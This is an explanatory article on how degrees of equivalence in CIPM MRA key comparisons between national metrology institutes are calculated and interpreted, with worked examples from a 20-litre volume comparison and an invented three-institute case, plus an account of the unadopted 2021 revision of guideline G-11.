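# Degrees of equivalence between national measurement institutes: how they are calculated and what they mean

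## What a key comparison produces

A degree of equivalence consists of two numbers, the difference between one country's result for a measured object and a reference value agreed by several countries, and the uncertainty of that difference. National metrology institutes (NMIs), such as NIST in the United States, PTB in Germany and INMETRO in Brazil, publish these numbers and keep their countries' measurement standards. An NMI realises units such as the kilogram or the volt as accurately as it can and calibrates other laboratories' instruments against them. Those laboratories in turn calibrate instruments for industry, hospitals and inspectors, so the reading on a petrol pump can be traced through a chain of calibrations to the national standard.

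Trade extends that chain across borders. Suppose a firm in Brazil sells measuring vessels to Portugal, and a Brazilian laboratory has certified their volume. A Portuguese regulator can reasonably accept the certificate only if it has some reason to believe that a litre in Brazil equals a litre in Portugal within a known margin. Otherwise, someone has to pay for a second calibration. Accreditors and regulators therefore agree to accept certificates from one another's countries, and those agreements are only as reliable as the national standards they depend on.

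### The 1999 arrangement

The CIPM MRA is meant to supply that ground. The International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM), which works under the Metre Convention, drew it up. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), near Paris, coordinates the arrangement and runs its public database. Institutes from 38 states signed it in October 1999, along with two international organisations, according to BIPM's *Revised CIPM MRA documents* (2021). By March 2022 it had 252 participating institutes, according to the minutes in BIPM's *Report of the 45th Meeting of the JCRB* (2022).

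CIPM's *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (1999) is a technical arrangement between institute directors and is not legally binding. Signatories recognise the degrees of equivalence of one another's standards, and may also recognise one another's calibration certificates for listed services. In return, they agree to take part in key comparisons, and in supplementary comparisons where appropriate, and to run a quality system that their peers can review. Each institute remains solely responsible for its own measurements.

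### One object, eight institutes

In a key comparison, several institutes measure the same object or material and publish the results. The CIPM's consultative committees, one for each broad field, choose which comparisons to hold. Between 2012 and 2014, for example, eight institutes measured the volume of two 20-litre vessels. The *Key Comparison Report Template* (2022), from the Consultative Committee for Mass and Related Quantities (CCM), reprints figures from that comparison with some editing.

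A pilot institute runs each comparison, in this case CENAM in Mexico. The pilot first writes a protocol covering how to handle the travelling object, what to measure and how to compute the reference value. BIPM's *Measurement comparisons in the CIPM MRA* (2021), which metrologists usually call CIPM MRA-G-11, sets out the rules for this stage and the later ones. The protocol lets each institute realise its standard in its own way, since the point is to compare the standards as they are. The object then travels to the participating institutes. In this comparison, the two vessels spent nearly eight months in Brazilian customs, apparently without harm.

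Each institute reports a measured value with a standard uncertainty, u. *Decision Tree for Key Comparisons* (Possolo, Koepke and colleagues, 2021) describes a standard uncertainty as the standard deviation of a probability distribution for the quantity. INMETRO, for example, reported 19 993.81 mL for one vessel, with u = 0.17 mL. Multiplying u by a coverage factor k gives the expanded uncertainty, U. With the usual k = 2, U is 0.34 mL, and the interval from 19 993.47 to 19 994.15 mL should contain the true volume with about 95% probability. The factor 2 suits a bell-shaped distribution based on plenty of data. An institute with only five degrees of freedom (roughly, six repeated readings) would need a factor of about 2.6 for the same probability.

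The travelling object adds some uncertainty. In a comparison of gas-flow standards, the pilot calibrated the travelling meter seven times, and its error varied over a range of 0.103%. Treating every value in that range as equally likely gives a standard uncertainty of 0.030%. The pilot combined this with a much smaller term for temperature and then with each participant's own uncertainty.

After the institutes submit their results, the pilot looks for anomalies. If a value seems odd, the pilot asks the institute to check its arithmetic, without revealing the size or sign of the apparent problem. If the institute finds no mistake, the value stands.

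The next step is to calculate the reference value, formally the key comparison reference value (KCRV). Possolo and colleagues point out that the CIPM MRA does not prescribe a method for this. For the 20-litre vessel, the institutes took a weighted mean, which gives more weight to results with smaller stated uncertainties. INMETRO's result carried about 32% of the weight and Portugal's IPQ's about 2%. The mean was 19 993.53 mL, with a standard uncertainty of 0.096 mL, smaller than any single participant's.

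Subtracting the reference value from each result gives the deviations below. The first three columns come from the CCM template, and the last two are calculated from them using the formula the committee recommends, with k = 2.

| Institute | Measured volume (mL) | Standard uncertainty (mL) | Deviation (mL) | Expanded uncertainty of the deviation (mL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CENAM (Mexico) | 19 993.50 | 0.40 | −0.03 | 0.78 |
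| NIST (United States) | 19 993.39 | 0.58 | −0.14 | 1.14 |
| IPQ (Portugal) | 19 992.97 | 0.69 | −0.56 | 1.37 |
| VSL (Netherlands) | 19 993.25 | 0.34 | −0.28 | 0.65 |
| SP (Sweden) | 19 993.45 | 0.25 | −0.08 | 0.46 |
| INRIM (Italy) | 19 993.55 | 0.19 | +0.02 | 0.33 |
| NIM (China) | 19 993.14 | 0.30 | −0.39 | 0.57 |
| INMETRO (Brazil) | 19 993.81 | 0.17 | +0.28 | 0.28 |

The last column is slightly smaller than twice the third, even though the reference value has its own uncertainty, because an institute's result and the reference value are correlated. This means that an error in one tends to go with an error in the other. INMETRO's result has a 32% weight in the reference value, so if that result were 1 mL too high, the reference value would rise by 0.32 mL and the deviation would grow by only 0.68 mL. The formula has to allow for this. Institutes' results can also be correlated with each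 other. If one laboratory has its standard calibrated at another, it inherits the other's error, and the CCM requires pilots to list such links and take them into account.

The report then goes through three stages. Only the participants see Draft A. They may correct typing or transcription errors in their results, but a participant cannot withdraw a poor result unless the cause lies outside its own performance, such as a travelling object that drifted badly. It can ask for a new comparison with one other institute. Draft B goes to the consultative committee, and after the committee approves it, the Final Report enters the public database. Since the end of 2025, BIPM has posted the reports on its own site under *CIPM MRA Comparison reports*; before that, they appeared as supplements to the journal *Metrologia*.

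Institutes that did not take part in the original comparison can still obtain a degree of equivalence by joining a regional one. The organisers link the two comparisons through institutes that took part in both. A degree of equivalence obtained this way has the same official status as one from the original comparison.

The same database lists each institute's calibration and measurement capabilities (CMCs), which are the services it offers its customers, each with an uncertainty, normally at the 95% level. INMETRO's CMC for volume at 20 litres was 0.010%, so a customer sending in a 20-litre vessel could expect an expanded uncertainty of about 2 mL. The database held nearly 25,900 CMCs in September 2021, according to BIPM's *Report of the 44th Meeting of the JCRB* (2021). Degrees of equivalence matter in practice mostly because the CIPM requires CMCs to be consistent with comparison results.

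### The official definitions

Paragraph T.2 of the technical supplement to the CIPM MRA defines the degree of equivalence as "the degree to which a standard is consistent with the key comparison reference value". It consists of the deviation from the reference value and the uncertainty of that deviation "at a 95 % level of confidence". This is the unilateral degree of equivalence, and each row of the table above gives one.

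T.2 also covers pairs of institutes. The pairwise (or bilateral) degree of equivalence is the difference between the two institutes' deviations from the reference value, together with the uncertainty of that difference at the 95% level. The reference value cancels, so the difference equals one measured value minus the other. The largest difference in the 20-litre comparison was between INMETRO and IPQ, at 0.84 mL (0.28 minus −0.56), with an expanded uncertainty of about 1.42 mL if the two results are independent.

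The CIPM acknowledges in paragraph T.3 that an individual institute's value may be closer to the true SI value than the reference value is, but it keeps the reference value as the common basis for comparison. Under the same paragraph, a consultative committee may decide in exceptional cases that, for technical reasons, no reference value is appropriate. The results are then expressed only as pairwise degrees of equivalence.

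BIPM guideline G-11 repeats the unilateral definition almost word for word and adds that in practice k = 2 is often used to approximate the 95% level. It does not include pairwise values. The original plan for the database included them, but the CCM now tells pilots to omit them "for space reasons". A comparison among eight institutes produces eight deviations but 28 pairwise values.

### Reading a graph of equivalence

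Most readers see degrees of equivalence in a graph of equivalence, where the horizontal axis represents the reference value and zero means exact agreement with it. Each institute has a point at its deviation and a vertical bar extending one expanded uncertainty above and below. According to the CCM, a bar that touches the axis is a good indicator that the institute meets its uncertainty claim. The CCM gives this advice for its own field, and the CIPM has no such rule in T.2.

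In a second volume comparison, of a micropipette, seven of the eight institutes had uncertainty bars that crossed zero. Mexico's CENAM, for instance, had a deviation of −0.07 µL with an expanded uncertainty of 0.27 µL. The exception was INMETRO, which had a deviation of 0.56 µL with an expanded uncertainty of 0.37 µL, so its bar ran from 0.19 to 0.93 µL and did not include zero.

The length of the bar matters as much as the height of the point. In the 20-litre table, IPQ's deviation is twice INMETRO's, yet IPQ's bar easily crosses zero while INMETRO's only just reaches it, because INMETRO claimed a much smaller uncertainty. An institute can make its bar cross zero by measuring well or by claiming a large uncertainty, and a reader cannot tell which from the graph alone.

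A reader can measure the gap between two points on the graph, but cannot determine the uncertainty of that gap from the graph alone. The two uncertainty bars both depend on the same reference value, so they cannot be combined as if they were independent.

### What the definitions leave open

In G-11, the BIPM describes degrees of equivalence as the degrees to which national standards are consistent with reference values "and hence consistent with other national standards". The CIPM used nearly the same words in the preamble of 1999. The word "hence" implies that any two institutes that agree with a common value also agree with each other, which metrologists who prefer pairwise comparisons dispute.

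The official texts also don't explain what the 95% means statistically. For a single measured value it is fairly clear that the interval should contain the true value with that probability. For a deviation, neither the CIPM nor the BIPM says what the interval should contain, or what a reader should conclude when it excludes zero. Elsewhere in the supplement, the CIPM attaches consequences to a "significant unresolved deviation" without defining "significant".

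*CIPM MRA-G-11 v1.2* (Possolo, 2021) sets out changes to the guideline proposed by a task group that Possolo led. The JCRB, the joint committee of the regional metrology organisations and BIPM, had asked the group to review the guideline's statistics. Under the draft, the interval around a deviation would include the true value of the difference between the institute's result and the reference value with 95% probability. The uncertainty would have to reflect the correlation between the result and the reference value, and also any dark uncertainty, meaning scatter between institutes beyond what their stated uncertainties explain. Each committee could choose whether to report pairwise values again.

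The consultative committees did not agree on it. According to BIPM's minutes from March 2022, four of them doubted that the guideline was the right place for so much detail, and two worried about complicated effects on CMCs. The chair, Martin Milton, said the committees held very different views on dark uncertainty and recommended waiting until all of them had settled their opinions. None of the actions from the JCRB's next meeting, listed in BIPM's *Report of the 47th Meeting of the JCRB* (2024), concerns the guideline. Version 1.1, dated 18 January 2021, was still on BIPM's website in April 2025 and appears to remain in force.

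## How the deviation and its uncertainty are calculated

The CIPM MRA defines both kinds of degree of equivalence in words and gives no formula for either. The Consultative Committee for Thermometry, CCT (2026), calls the official information "terse, ambiguous and under-determined" in its *Guide to the Analysis of CCT Key Comparison Results*. Metrologists had to supply the formulas themselves, and did so fairly early. Bich, Cox and colleagues (2002), in *Proposed guidelines for the evaluation of key comparison data*, put forward two procedures for the simplest kind of comparison, in which one travelling standard goes round all the participants. Procedure A uses the weighted mean. Thang and Nguyen (2010), in *Degrees of Equivalence in a Key Comparison*, quote two formulas that suit it and credit them to a 2002 paper by Cox:

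u(dᵢ)² = uᵢ² − u(R)²

u(dᵢⱼ)² = uᵢ² + uⱼ²

Here uᵢ is the standard uncertainty of institute i, R is the reference value, dᵢ is the institute's deviation from R, and dᵢⱼ is the difference between institutes i and j. The minus sign in the first formula and the plus sign in the second are each correct only under certain conditions. The minus sign may be surprising, because uncertainties normally add when one quantity is subtracted from another.

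A small invented comparison shows where the formulas come from and where they fail. Institutes A, B and C measure the same stable object and report values of 10, 13 and 12 in arbitrary units. Their standard uncertainties are 1, 2 and 2, and their errors are independent. All expanded uncertainties below use k = 2.

### The reference value

Most reference values are weighted sums of the results:

R = Σ aⱼxⱼ

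The weights aⱼ add up to 1. In a simple average of n results, each weight is 1/n. In the weighted mean, each weight is proportional to 1/uⱼ², so an institute that states half the uncertainty of another gets four times the weight. For A, B and C, the values of 1/uⱼ² are 1, 0.25 and 0.25. Dividing each by their sum, 1.5, gives weights of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The reference value is then 10.83.

When errors are independent, their variances (squared standard uncertainties) add, each multiplied by the square of its weight:

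u(R)² = Σ aⱼ²uⱼ²

In the example this is 0.444 + 0.111 + 0.111 = 0.667, so u(R) is 0.82. For the weighted mean, the sum always equals 1 divided by the total of the 1/u² values, here 1/1.5.

Kacker, Datla and Parr (2003), in *Statistical Interpretation of Key Comparison Reference Value and Degrees of Equivalence*, explain that the weighted mean has the smallest variance of any unbiased weighted sum if every institute's errors centre on the true value and the stated uncertainties are right. If some of the stated uncertainties are unreliable, a simple average may be better. In the example, the simple average is 11.67, with a standard uncertainty of 1.00. It differs from the weighted mean by 0.83, which is as much as A's result does.

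### The deviation from the reference value

A's deviation is 10 − 10.83 = −0.83. Its uncertainty takes a little more work, because A's result appears twice in that subtraction, once on its own and once inside the reference value. Collecting the two appearances gives

dᵢ = (1 − aᵢ)xᵢ − (the weighted sum of the other results)

Now every result appears only once, and the variances of independent results add:

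u(dᵢ)² = (1 − aᵢ)²uᵢ² + Σ aⱼ²uⱼ², summed over the other institutes

Expanding the square gives 1 − 2aᵢ + aᵢ². The aᵢ²uᵢ² part can move into the sum, which then runs over all the institutes:

u(dᵢ)² = (1 − 2aᵢ)uᵢ² + Σ aⱼ²uⱼ²

This formula holds for any fixed weights, provided the results are independent. The sum at the end is just u(R)², so another way to write it is

u(dᵢ)² = uᵢ² + u(R)² − 2aᵢuᵢ²

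The first two terms would be enough if the institute's result and the reference value were uncorrelated. The last term corrects for their correlation. Their covariance, aᵢuᵢ², measures how far an error in one carries over into the other.

For A, the formula gives a variance of 1 + 0.667 − 1.333 = 0.333, so the standard uncertainty of the deviation is 0.58 and the expanded uncertainty U is 1.15. Leaving out the correlation would give a variance of 1 + 0.667 = 1.667 and an expanded uncertainty of 2.58, more than twice as large. A's interval would then run from −3.4 to +1.7 instead of the correct −2.0 to +0.3.

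The weighted mean makes the formula shorter still. Since aᵢ is 1/uᵢ² divided by the total of all the 1/u² values, multiplying it by uᵢ² leaves 1 over that total, which is u(R)². The covariance is thus the same for every institute, whatever its weight. Substituting it gives uᵢ² + u(R)² − 2u(R)², or

u(dᵢ)² = uᵢ² − u(R)²

For B and C this comes to 4 − 0.667 = 3.333, and an expanded uncertainty of 3.65.

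This short formula is easy to misapply. If the pilot chose the simple average, with u(R) = 1.00, subtracting would give A an uncertainty of 1 − 1 = 0, as though its deviation were known perfectly. The general formula, with aᵢ = 1/3, gives an expanded uncertainty of 2.31. Pilots do choose reference values other than the weighted mean. Of the eleven comparisons of temperature and humidity standards that CCT lists, five used the weighted mean, two the simple average, two the median, and one a weighted mean that allows for dark uncertainty. One had no reference value.

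The median is not a weighted sum with fixed weights, so none of these formulas covers it. In such cases, a computer can simulate the comparison instead. It draws a random value for each institute from the distribution that the institute's result and uncertainty describe, calculates the reference value from those draws, records the difference between each draw and the reference value, and repeats this many thousands of times. Each draw serves as the institute's result and also goes into the reference value, so the simulation accounts for the correlation between them. Possolo's 2021 draft would have let pilots take the expanded uncertainty from the simulated values, as half the length of the symmetrical interval around the deviation that contains 95% of them. The draft also dropped the suggestion that k is normally 2.

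### An institute outside the reference value

Some institutes receive a degree of equivalence although their results played no part in the reference value. Their weight is zero, so the correlation term vanishes and the general formula becomes

u(dᵢ)² = uᵢ² + u(R)²

The sign changes because part of an institute's error cancels when its result is included in the reference value, as with INMETRO's 20-litre result. If the result is not included, the deviation contains both the institute's full error and the error of the reference value.

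Committees disagree about when to exclude an institute's result from the reference value. In length measurement, the *Guide to preparation of Key Comparison Reports in Dimensional Metrology* (Lewis and Coveney, 2020) tells pilots to exclude outlying results but keep them in the report. CCT does not accept a statistical test alone and asks for a substantive reason, such as a faulty calibration. If the pilot excluded A, the reference value would be 12.5 and A's published deviation would go from −0.83 with U = 1.15 to −2.5 with U = 3.46, even though A's measurement had not changed.

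Exclusion does not always make an institute independent, either. In one humidity comparison, the participants left out an institute's results at the three highest temperatures because its standard was traceable to another participant's. The two institutes still shared an error, and the other one was still in the reference value. The formula that covers this case, and all the others, is

u(dᵢ)² = uᵢ² + u(R)² − 2 Σ aⱼ cov(xᵢ, xⱼ)

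where cov(xᵢ, xⱼ) is the covariance between two results, and the covariance of a result with itself is uᵢ². With correlated results, u(R)² needs covariance terms of its own as well. If the pilot allows for dark uncertainty, the variances grow and the weights shift with them.

### The difference between two institutes

The pairwise value is simpler to calculate, since it is just xᵢ − xⱼ. CCT drops the reference value from its own definition altogether, so that a pilot can calculate the pairwise values before anyone has settled how to compute a reference value. The uncertainty is

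u(dᵢⱼ)² = uᵢ² + uⱼ² − 2 cov(xᵢ, xⱼ)

For independent results, the covariance is zero. The difference between A and B is 10 − 13 = −3.0, its variance is 1 + 4 = 5, and its expanded uncertainty is 4.47.

Suppose instead that B and C both had their standards calibrated at the same laboratory, and that this calibration contributes 1 unit to each one's standard uncertainty of 2. Any error from that calibration is in both results, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The covariance is 1² = 1, so the variance of the difference falls from 8 to 6, and the expanded uncertainty from 5.66 to 4.90.

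Thermometry comparisons often have a correlation of this kind built in. Two institutes each calibrate a platinum resistance thermometer and send it to the pilot, which measures both. The difference between the two institutes then depends on four measurements, two of them the pilot's. A persistent error in the pilot's equipment affects both of its readings and cancels. Pilots therefore count only the random part of their own uncertainty, which they can estimate from repeated readings, and add an allowance for the drift of each thermometer. This assumes that the two readings share the persistent part completely, which is reasonable when the same equipment made both.

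The expanded uncertainty of the difference between A and B is 4.47. Readers of a published comparison usually have only the deviations and their expanded uncertainties. If they combine the two uncertainties in quadrature (squaring them, adding them and taking the square root), they get √(1.15² + 3.65²) = 3.83, which is too small.

The shortfall comes from a correlation between the two deviations. If A's result were 1 unit too high, A's deviation would rise by 0.33 while B's would fall by 0.67, because the reference value had moved up underneath it. Errors that push two deviations apart make the gap between them more uncertain than quadrature allows. With a weighted mean and independent results, the covariance between any two deviations is exactly −u(R)², and quadrature misses 2u(R)² of the variance. A reader who knows U(R) can put it back:

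U(dᵢⱼ)² = U(dᵢ)² + U(dⱼ)² + 2U(R)²

For A and B, 1.33 + 13.33 + 5.33 = 20, and the square root is 4.47 again.

In a real comparison, the size of the error depends on the pair of institutes, and quadrature understates the uncertainty most for pairs that report the smallest uncertainties. For the 20-litre vessel, quadrature gives 1.40 mL for Brazil's INMETRO and Portugal's IPQ, close to the correct value of 1.42 mL, because IPQ's uncertainty is much larger than the other contributions. For INMETRO and Italy's INRIM, the two institutes with the most weight, quadrature gives 0.43 mL and the correct value is 0.51 mL.

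The rule has exceptions. If one institute of the pair is inside the weighted mean and the other is outside and independent, quadrature is exactly right. If both are outside, quadrature overstates the uncertainty, because the error of the reference value is common to both deviations and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. So a reader needs to know which institutes contributed to the reference value before combining two published uncertainties. The pilot can spare readers this arithmetic by using suitable software. According to CCT, the NIST Consensus Builder, a free web tool, calculates both kinds of degree of equivalence with correct uncertainties, while the NIST Decision Tree gives only the unilateral kind.

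### Leaving an institute's own result out

A pilot can avoid the correlation between a result and the reference value by computing a separate reference value for each institute from the other institutes' results, which gives a leave-one-out degree of equivalence. For A, the reference value is the weighted mean of 13 and 12, which is 12.5 with a standard uncertainty of 1.41. A's deviation from this value is −2.5, with a variance of 1 + 2 = 3 and an expanded uncertainty of 3.46.

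Those are the numbers that A would have received if the pilot had excluded it. They are also exactly three times the conventional ones, −0.83 and 1.15, which is no accident. The other institutes' weights add up to 1 − aᵢ, so the weighted sum of their results equals (1 − aᵢ) times their own weighted mean. Putting this into the expression for the deviation gives

dᵢ = (1 − aᵢ) × (xᵢ − the weighted mean of the others)

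The bracket is the leave-one-out deviation. Multiplying a quantity by a constant multiplies its uncertainty by the same constant, so dividing the conventional deviation and its uncertainty by 1 − aᵢ gives the leave-one-out values. A's weight is 2/3, so both values triple.

| Institute | Weight | Deviation | U | Leave-one-out deviation | Leave-one-out U | En (both versions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
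| A | 0.67 | −0.83 | 1.15 | −2.50 | 3.46 | −0.72 |
| B | 0.17 | +2.17 | 3.65 | +2.60 | 4.38 | +0.59 |
| C | 0.17 | +1.17 | 3.65 | +1.40 | 4.38 | +0.32 |

The last column gives the normalised error, En, which is the deviation divided by its expanded uncertainty. Metrologists conventionally read a value between −1 and 1 as agreement. The factor 1 − aᵢ appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels, and En is the same in both versions. An interval that includes zero in one version therefore also includes it in the other.

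A has the smallest deviation in the conventional column, partly because the reference value is mostly A's own result. In the leave-one-out column, which compares each institute's result with those of the other two, C has the smallest deviation and A's is almost as large as B's.

The effect becomes extreme when an institute states a very small uncertainty. If A had reported the same 10 with a standard uncertainty of 0.1, it would have 99.5% of the weight. Its published deviation would be −0.012 with U = 0.014, which looks negligible, but its leave-one-out deviation would still be −2.5, with U = 2.84. En would be −0.88 in both versions, so the smaller uncertainty would bring A closer to the conventional limit. CCT wants pilots to use a procedure that limits the influence of results with unusually small uncertainties.

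Real comparisons are usually less lopsided, but the effect is visible. For the 20-litre vessel, leaving out INMETRO's own result raises its deviation from 0.28 mL to 0.40 mL and U from 0.28 mL to 0.41 mL. For IPQ, which had very little weight, the two versions are nearly identical.

The exact scaling depends on the other institutes' weights staying in the same proportions when one institute is removed. This is true of the weighted mean and the simple average. The median has no such weights, and in a method that estimates dark uncertainty from the data, removing a result changes that estimate and therefore the relative weights of the remaining results. En can then differ between the conventional and leave-one-out calculations, and the latter may give information that the conventional table does not contain.

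### The 2021 proposal

Antonio Possolo's task group wanted BIPM's guideline on comparisons to include leave-one-out values as a supporting check. Its draft would have required pilots to corroborate the reference value and the degrees of equivalence with generally accepted statistical diagnostics, such as leave-one-out values. In the accompanying explanation, Possolo says that the draft suggests leave-one-out values but does not require them. The conventional degrees of equivalence would have stayed in the table.

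Possolo gives two arguments for the leave-one-out approach. The first is convenience, since a result is independent of a reference value that excludes it, which makes the uncertainty easy to calculate. (He writes that the leave-one-out *deviation* is uncorrelated with that reference value, which can't be right, because the deviation is calculated from it.) The second is realism. Statisticians often test a prediction on data that weren't used to produce it (cross-validation), and a leave-one-out deviation does the same for an institute. Possolo also notes that any institute whose result is excluded from the reference value already has a leave-one-out degree of equivalence in practice.

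However, he notes that the expanded uncertainties are likely to be larger and that linking a regional comparison to the original one may become more complicated. He therefore recommends using the values only to check how reliable the reference value is and how much leverage each institute has on it. In the example, removing A moves the reference value from 10.83 to 12.5, while removing B or C moves it by less than half a unit. If there are enough participants, pilots could also use the spread of these shifts as another estimate of the reference value's uncertainty.

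Possolo's case for keeping the conventional values is weaker than he suggests if institutes have persistent errors. He writes that the conventional and leave-one-out deviations estimate the same quantity, and that leaving a result out increases the uncertainty of the reference value only slightly. The increase is slight when many institutes share the weight evenly, but leaving out INMETRO raises the standard uncertainty from 0.096 to 0.116 mL for the 20-litre vessel, and leaving out A raises it from 0.82 to 1.41 in the invented example. The two deviations estimate the same quantity if no institute has a persistent error. If each institute has one, Thang and Nguyen show that its expected conventional deviation is its own error minus roughly the weighted mean of everyone's errors. If A's error were −3 and the others had none, its conventional deviation would average −1 and its leave-one-out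 deviation −3. An institute that wants to know the size of its own error would be better off with the leave-one-out deviation, despite its larger uncertainty.

However, a table in which every row uses a different reference value is harder to explain, and subtracting one row from another no longer gives the pairwise difference. A's leave-one-out deviation minus B's is −5.1, but the two results are 3.0 apart. This seems a better reason for keeping the conventional values than the size of the uncertainties, although Possolo does not mention it.

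By September 2021, all but one of the regional metrology organisations had agreed to the proposal, according to BIPM's minutes. EURAMET, the European organisation, sent comments, some of them substantive. The task group had no time to answer them jointly before the meeting, so Possolo drafted his own reply, and the JCRB sent everything to the nine consultative committees. Besides the doubts about excessive detail and effects on CMCs, two committees, those for chemistry and for photometry and radiometry, saw possible conflicts with their own policies, according to the March 2022 minutes (BIPM, 2022).

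The committees that had asked for more time did not change the outcome. According to the minutes in BIPM (2023), the chair, Martin Milton, asked the JCRB in March 2023 whether it would close the matter without revising the guideline, and added that the committees could use the task group's work in their own guidelines. A slide summary of the same meeting, also from BIPM (2023), describes the revision as "not sufficiently supported by CCs", the consultative committees. The JCRB did approve changes to the guideline in 2025, but they concern only where reports appear and how to word their titles, according to BIPM's *Outcomes of JCRB meetings*.

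The thermometry committee has since done roughly what Milton suggested. In its 2026 guide, it thanks Possolo for his support and, as in the 2021 draft, asks for uncertainties that account for correlation with the reference value and any dark uncertainty. The guide does not mention leave-one-out values.

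## The view that it tests an institute's claim

The formulas give each institute a deviation and an uncertainty, but the CIPM left open what anyone should conclude from them. One common view is that they are the result of a test. Nielsen, of the Danish Institute of Fundamental Metrology, took this view in a 2000 report quoted by Kacker and colleagues, writing that institutes compare measurements to find out whether their results are consistent given their stated uncertainties, and that the countries concerned should correct any inconsistency. In *Evaluating Inter-Laboratory Comparison Data*, Frahm and Wright write more specifically that comparisons mainly serve to demonstrate that the uncertainties laboratories claim for their services are correct.

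The argument for this view starts from the SI, under which a litre is the same in Brazil and in Portugal. A steel vessel has one volume at a given temperature, so if two institutes report different volumes for it, at least one has made an error. Each institute's stated uncertainty is a claim about how large its own error is likely to be. Normally nobody can check that claim, because a national institute has no higher laboratory to calibrate against. In a key comparison, however, several institutes measure the same object and state their uncertainties. If two results are too far apart for both claims to be plausible, at least one claim is probably wrong.

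Nielsen also considered what would happen if the institutes accepted the disagreement. Anyone relying on a foreign certificate would have to add a "between countries uncertainty", which Nielsen thought "in disharmony with the concept of the SI system of units". This would also affect customers of institutes that had done nothing wrong. For example, if institutes' results for 20-litre vessels were so scattered that everyone had to add a standard uncertainty of 0.5 mL to a foreign result, then even if INMETRO's own work was good, the expanded uncertainty of its result would rise from 0.34 mL to 1.06 mL.

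Recognition also requires deciding when a deviation is too large, because the public database either lists a service at a given uncertainty or does not. A rule fixed in advance seems the fairest way to decide, because the institutes are largely judging one another and would otherwise have a reason to argue about the method. Härtig and Kniel (2012), in *Valuable advices on comparison rules for unambiguous evaluation of measurement results*, report that discussions before comparisons are long because participants want a procedure that will give them favourable results.

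### En and its cutoff

According to Frahm and Wright, the most common criterion for assessing a laboratory's result is that the normalised error, En, must be between −1 and 1. If the institute's claim is right and the errors follow a bell-shaped distribution, En will be in that range about 95% of the time. A value outside it is either due to chance or a sign that something is wrong. Bich and colleagues use the same cutoff without calling it En. They class a result as discrepant if its deviation exceeds 2u(dᵢ), and note that about 5% of results will exceed that limit by chance.

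INMETRO's micropipette result had an En of about 1.5 and an uncertainty bar that did not include zero, so on this view INMETRO needed to explain the discrepancy.

### Testing the whole set

Before looking at individual institutes, a pilot can check whether the results are consistent as a group. Bich and colleagues included such a check in Procedure A. Maurice Cox, one of those colleagues, published the procedure in *Metrologia* later in 2002. CCM found in a 2016 survey that most of its comparisons used Cox's methods.

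The pilot divides each institute's deviation from the weighted mean by the institute's stated standard uncertainty, squares the result and adds up the squares:

χ² = Σ (xᵢ − R)² / uᵢ²

If the stated uncertainties are right, the sum will on average equal the number of institutes minus one. It is one less because the reference value is calculated from the same results, and so lies a little closer to them than the true value does. The set fails if a sum at least this large would occur less than 5% of the time by chance.

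For the 20-litre vessel, the sum was 5.85, a little below the average of 7 expected for eight institutes and far below the limit of 14.07. INMETRO contributed 2.59 of it, nearly half. For the invented institutes A, B and C, the sum is 0.69 + 1.17 + 0.34 = 2.21, against a limit of 5.99, so both sets pass.

If the set of results passes the test, the pilot accepts the weighted mean as the reference value and calculates the degrees of equivalence. If it fails, the pilot looks for results with deviations above 2u(dᵢ) and discusses them with the institutes concerned. Those institutes may supply corrected results, or all of them may agree to withdraw, and the pilot then starts again. This is possible only before the participants have seen Draft A, and only if there is enough time and money. Otherwise the pilot can use Procedure B, which takes the median as the reference value and simulates the uncertainties.

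The group test and En can disagree. If eight institutes state the same uncertainty and seven report exactly the same value, the eighth can have an En of almost 1.9 before the set fails the group test. Below that limit, a pilot following Procedure A goes straight to publication without investigating the eighth institute. If instead four institutes are 1.7 standard uncertainties above the reference value and four are 1.7 below it, every En is about 0.9 in size, but the chi-squared sum is 23 and the set fails. The pilot then knows that something is wrong but has no particular institute to question.

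A set can also fail when no institute made a mistake, because the test assumes that the travelling object was stable, the results were independent and the errors followed bell-shaped distributions. If the object drifted in transit, for example, the sum can exceed the limit.

### The same results under two reference values

A rule treats everyone alike only if everyone applies it in the same way. Härtig and Kniel, of Germany's PTB, took six results typical of gear measurement and calculated En using a weighted mean, a simple average and a median in turn as the reference value. The choice of reference value changed the verdict for some participants.

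Part of that change comes from a mistake, however. Härtig and Kniel used the short formula for the uncertainty of a deviation with all three reference values, but it holds only for the weighted mean. For the simple average, it gives participants C and D negative variances, and the paper lists En for both as undefined. It suggests ignoring the minus sign under the square root, but that doesn't give the right uncertainty. The last column below uses the general formula instead.

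| Participant | Result (µm) | Expanded uncertainty (µm) | Size of En, weighted mean | Size of En, simple average, as published | Size of En, simple average, general formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| B | +1.5 | 3.0 | 1.20 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| C | −2.5 | 0.4 | 1.43 | undefined | 1.90 |
| D | −2.0 | 0.5 | 0.21 | undefined | 1.17 |
| E | −0.5 | 2.0 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
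| F | −1.5 | 0.7 | 0.91 | 2.05 | 0.47 |

Their point still holds after the correction, but for a different participant, D, which passes comfortably under one reference value and fails under the other. F passes under both, and B fails under both, though only just with the simple average. Härtig and Kniel also found reports that did not state whether En was calculated from standard or expanded uncertainties, a choice that changes every value by a factor of two. They propose a single procedure for gear measurement that uses the weighted mean, k = 2 and every result, and they would like BIPM to set equally clear rules for all fields.

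The chi-squared sum for this set is 16.0, above the limit of 11.07, so under Procedure A the pilot would have asked B and C to check their work before publication. C's small stated uncertainty gives it 48% of the weight and pulls the reference value towards its result, but C still has the highest En of the six.

Nielsen's *Identification and Handling of Discrepant Measurements in Key Comparisons* (2003) shows that, in general, a test can identify a discrepant result even when its very small uncertainty pulls the reference value toward it. Nielsen adds that excluding such a result does not amplify its discrepancy, and concludes that exclusion should be uncontroversial. For a weighted mean with independent errors, the algebra of leave-one-out values supports this, since En is the same whether or not the result is excluded. But exclusion does increase the published deviation, from −0.41 to −0.79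 µm in C's case, and an institute may well object to that.

### After a discrepant result

Nielsen's argument depends on someone acting when results disagree, and the CIPM MRA has a procedure for that. Under BIPM's guideline G-11, the procedure starts when a comparison result is inconsistent with an institute's published CMCs. An institute that notices the problem must tell its regional metrology organisation. If the pilot or another participant notices it, the pilot writes to the institute and copies in the regional organisation. The consultative committee and the JCRB are also informed.

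The regional organisation then has 90 days to send them an action plan. If the problem remains unsolved six months after it was detected, the organisation must ask for the CMC to be greyed out, which removes it from the public database but allows it to return later. The consultative committee should also report the incident to the CIPM in its annual report.

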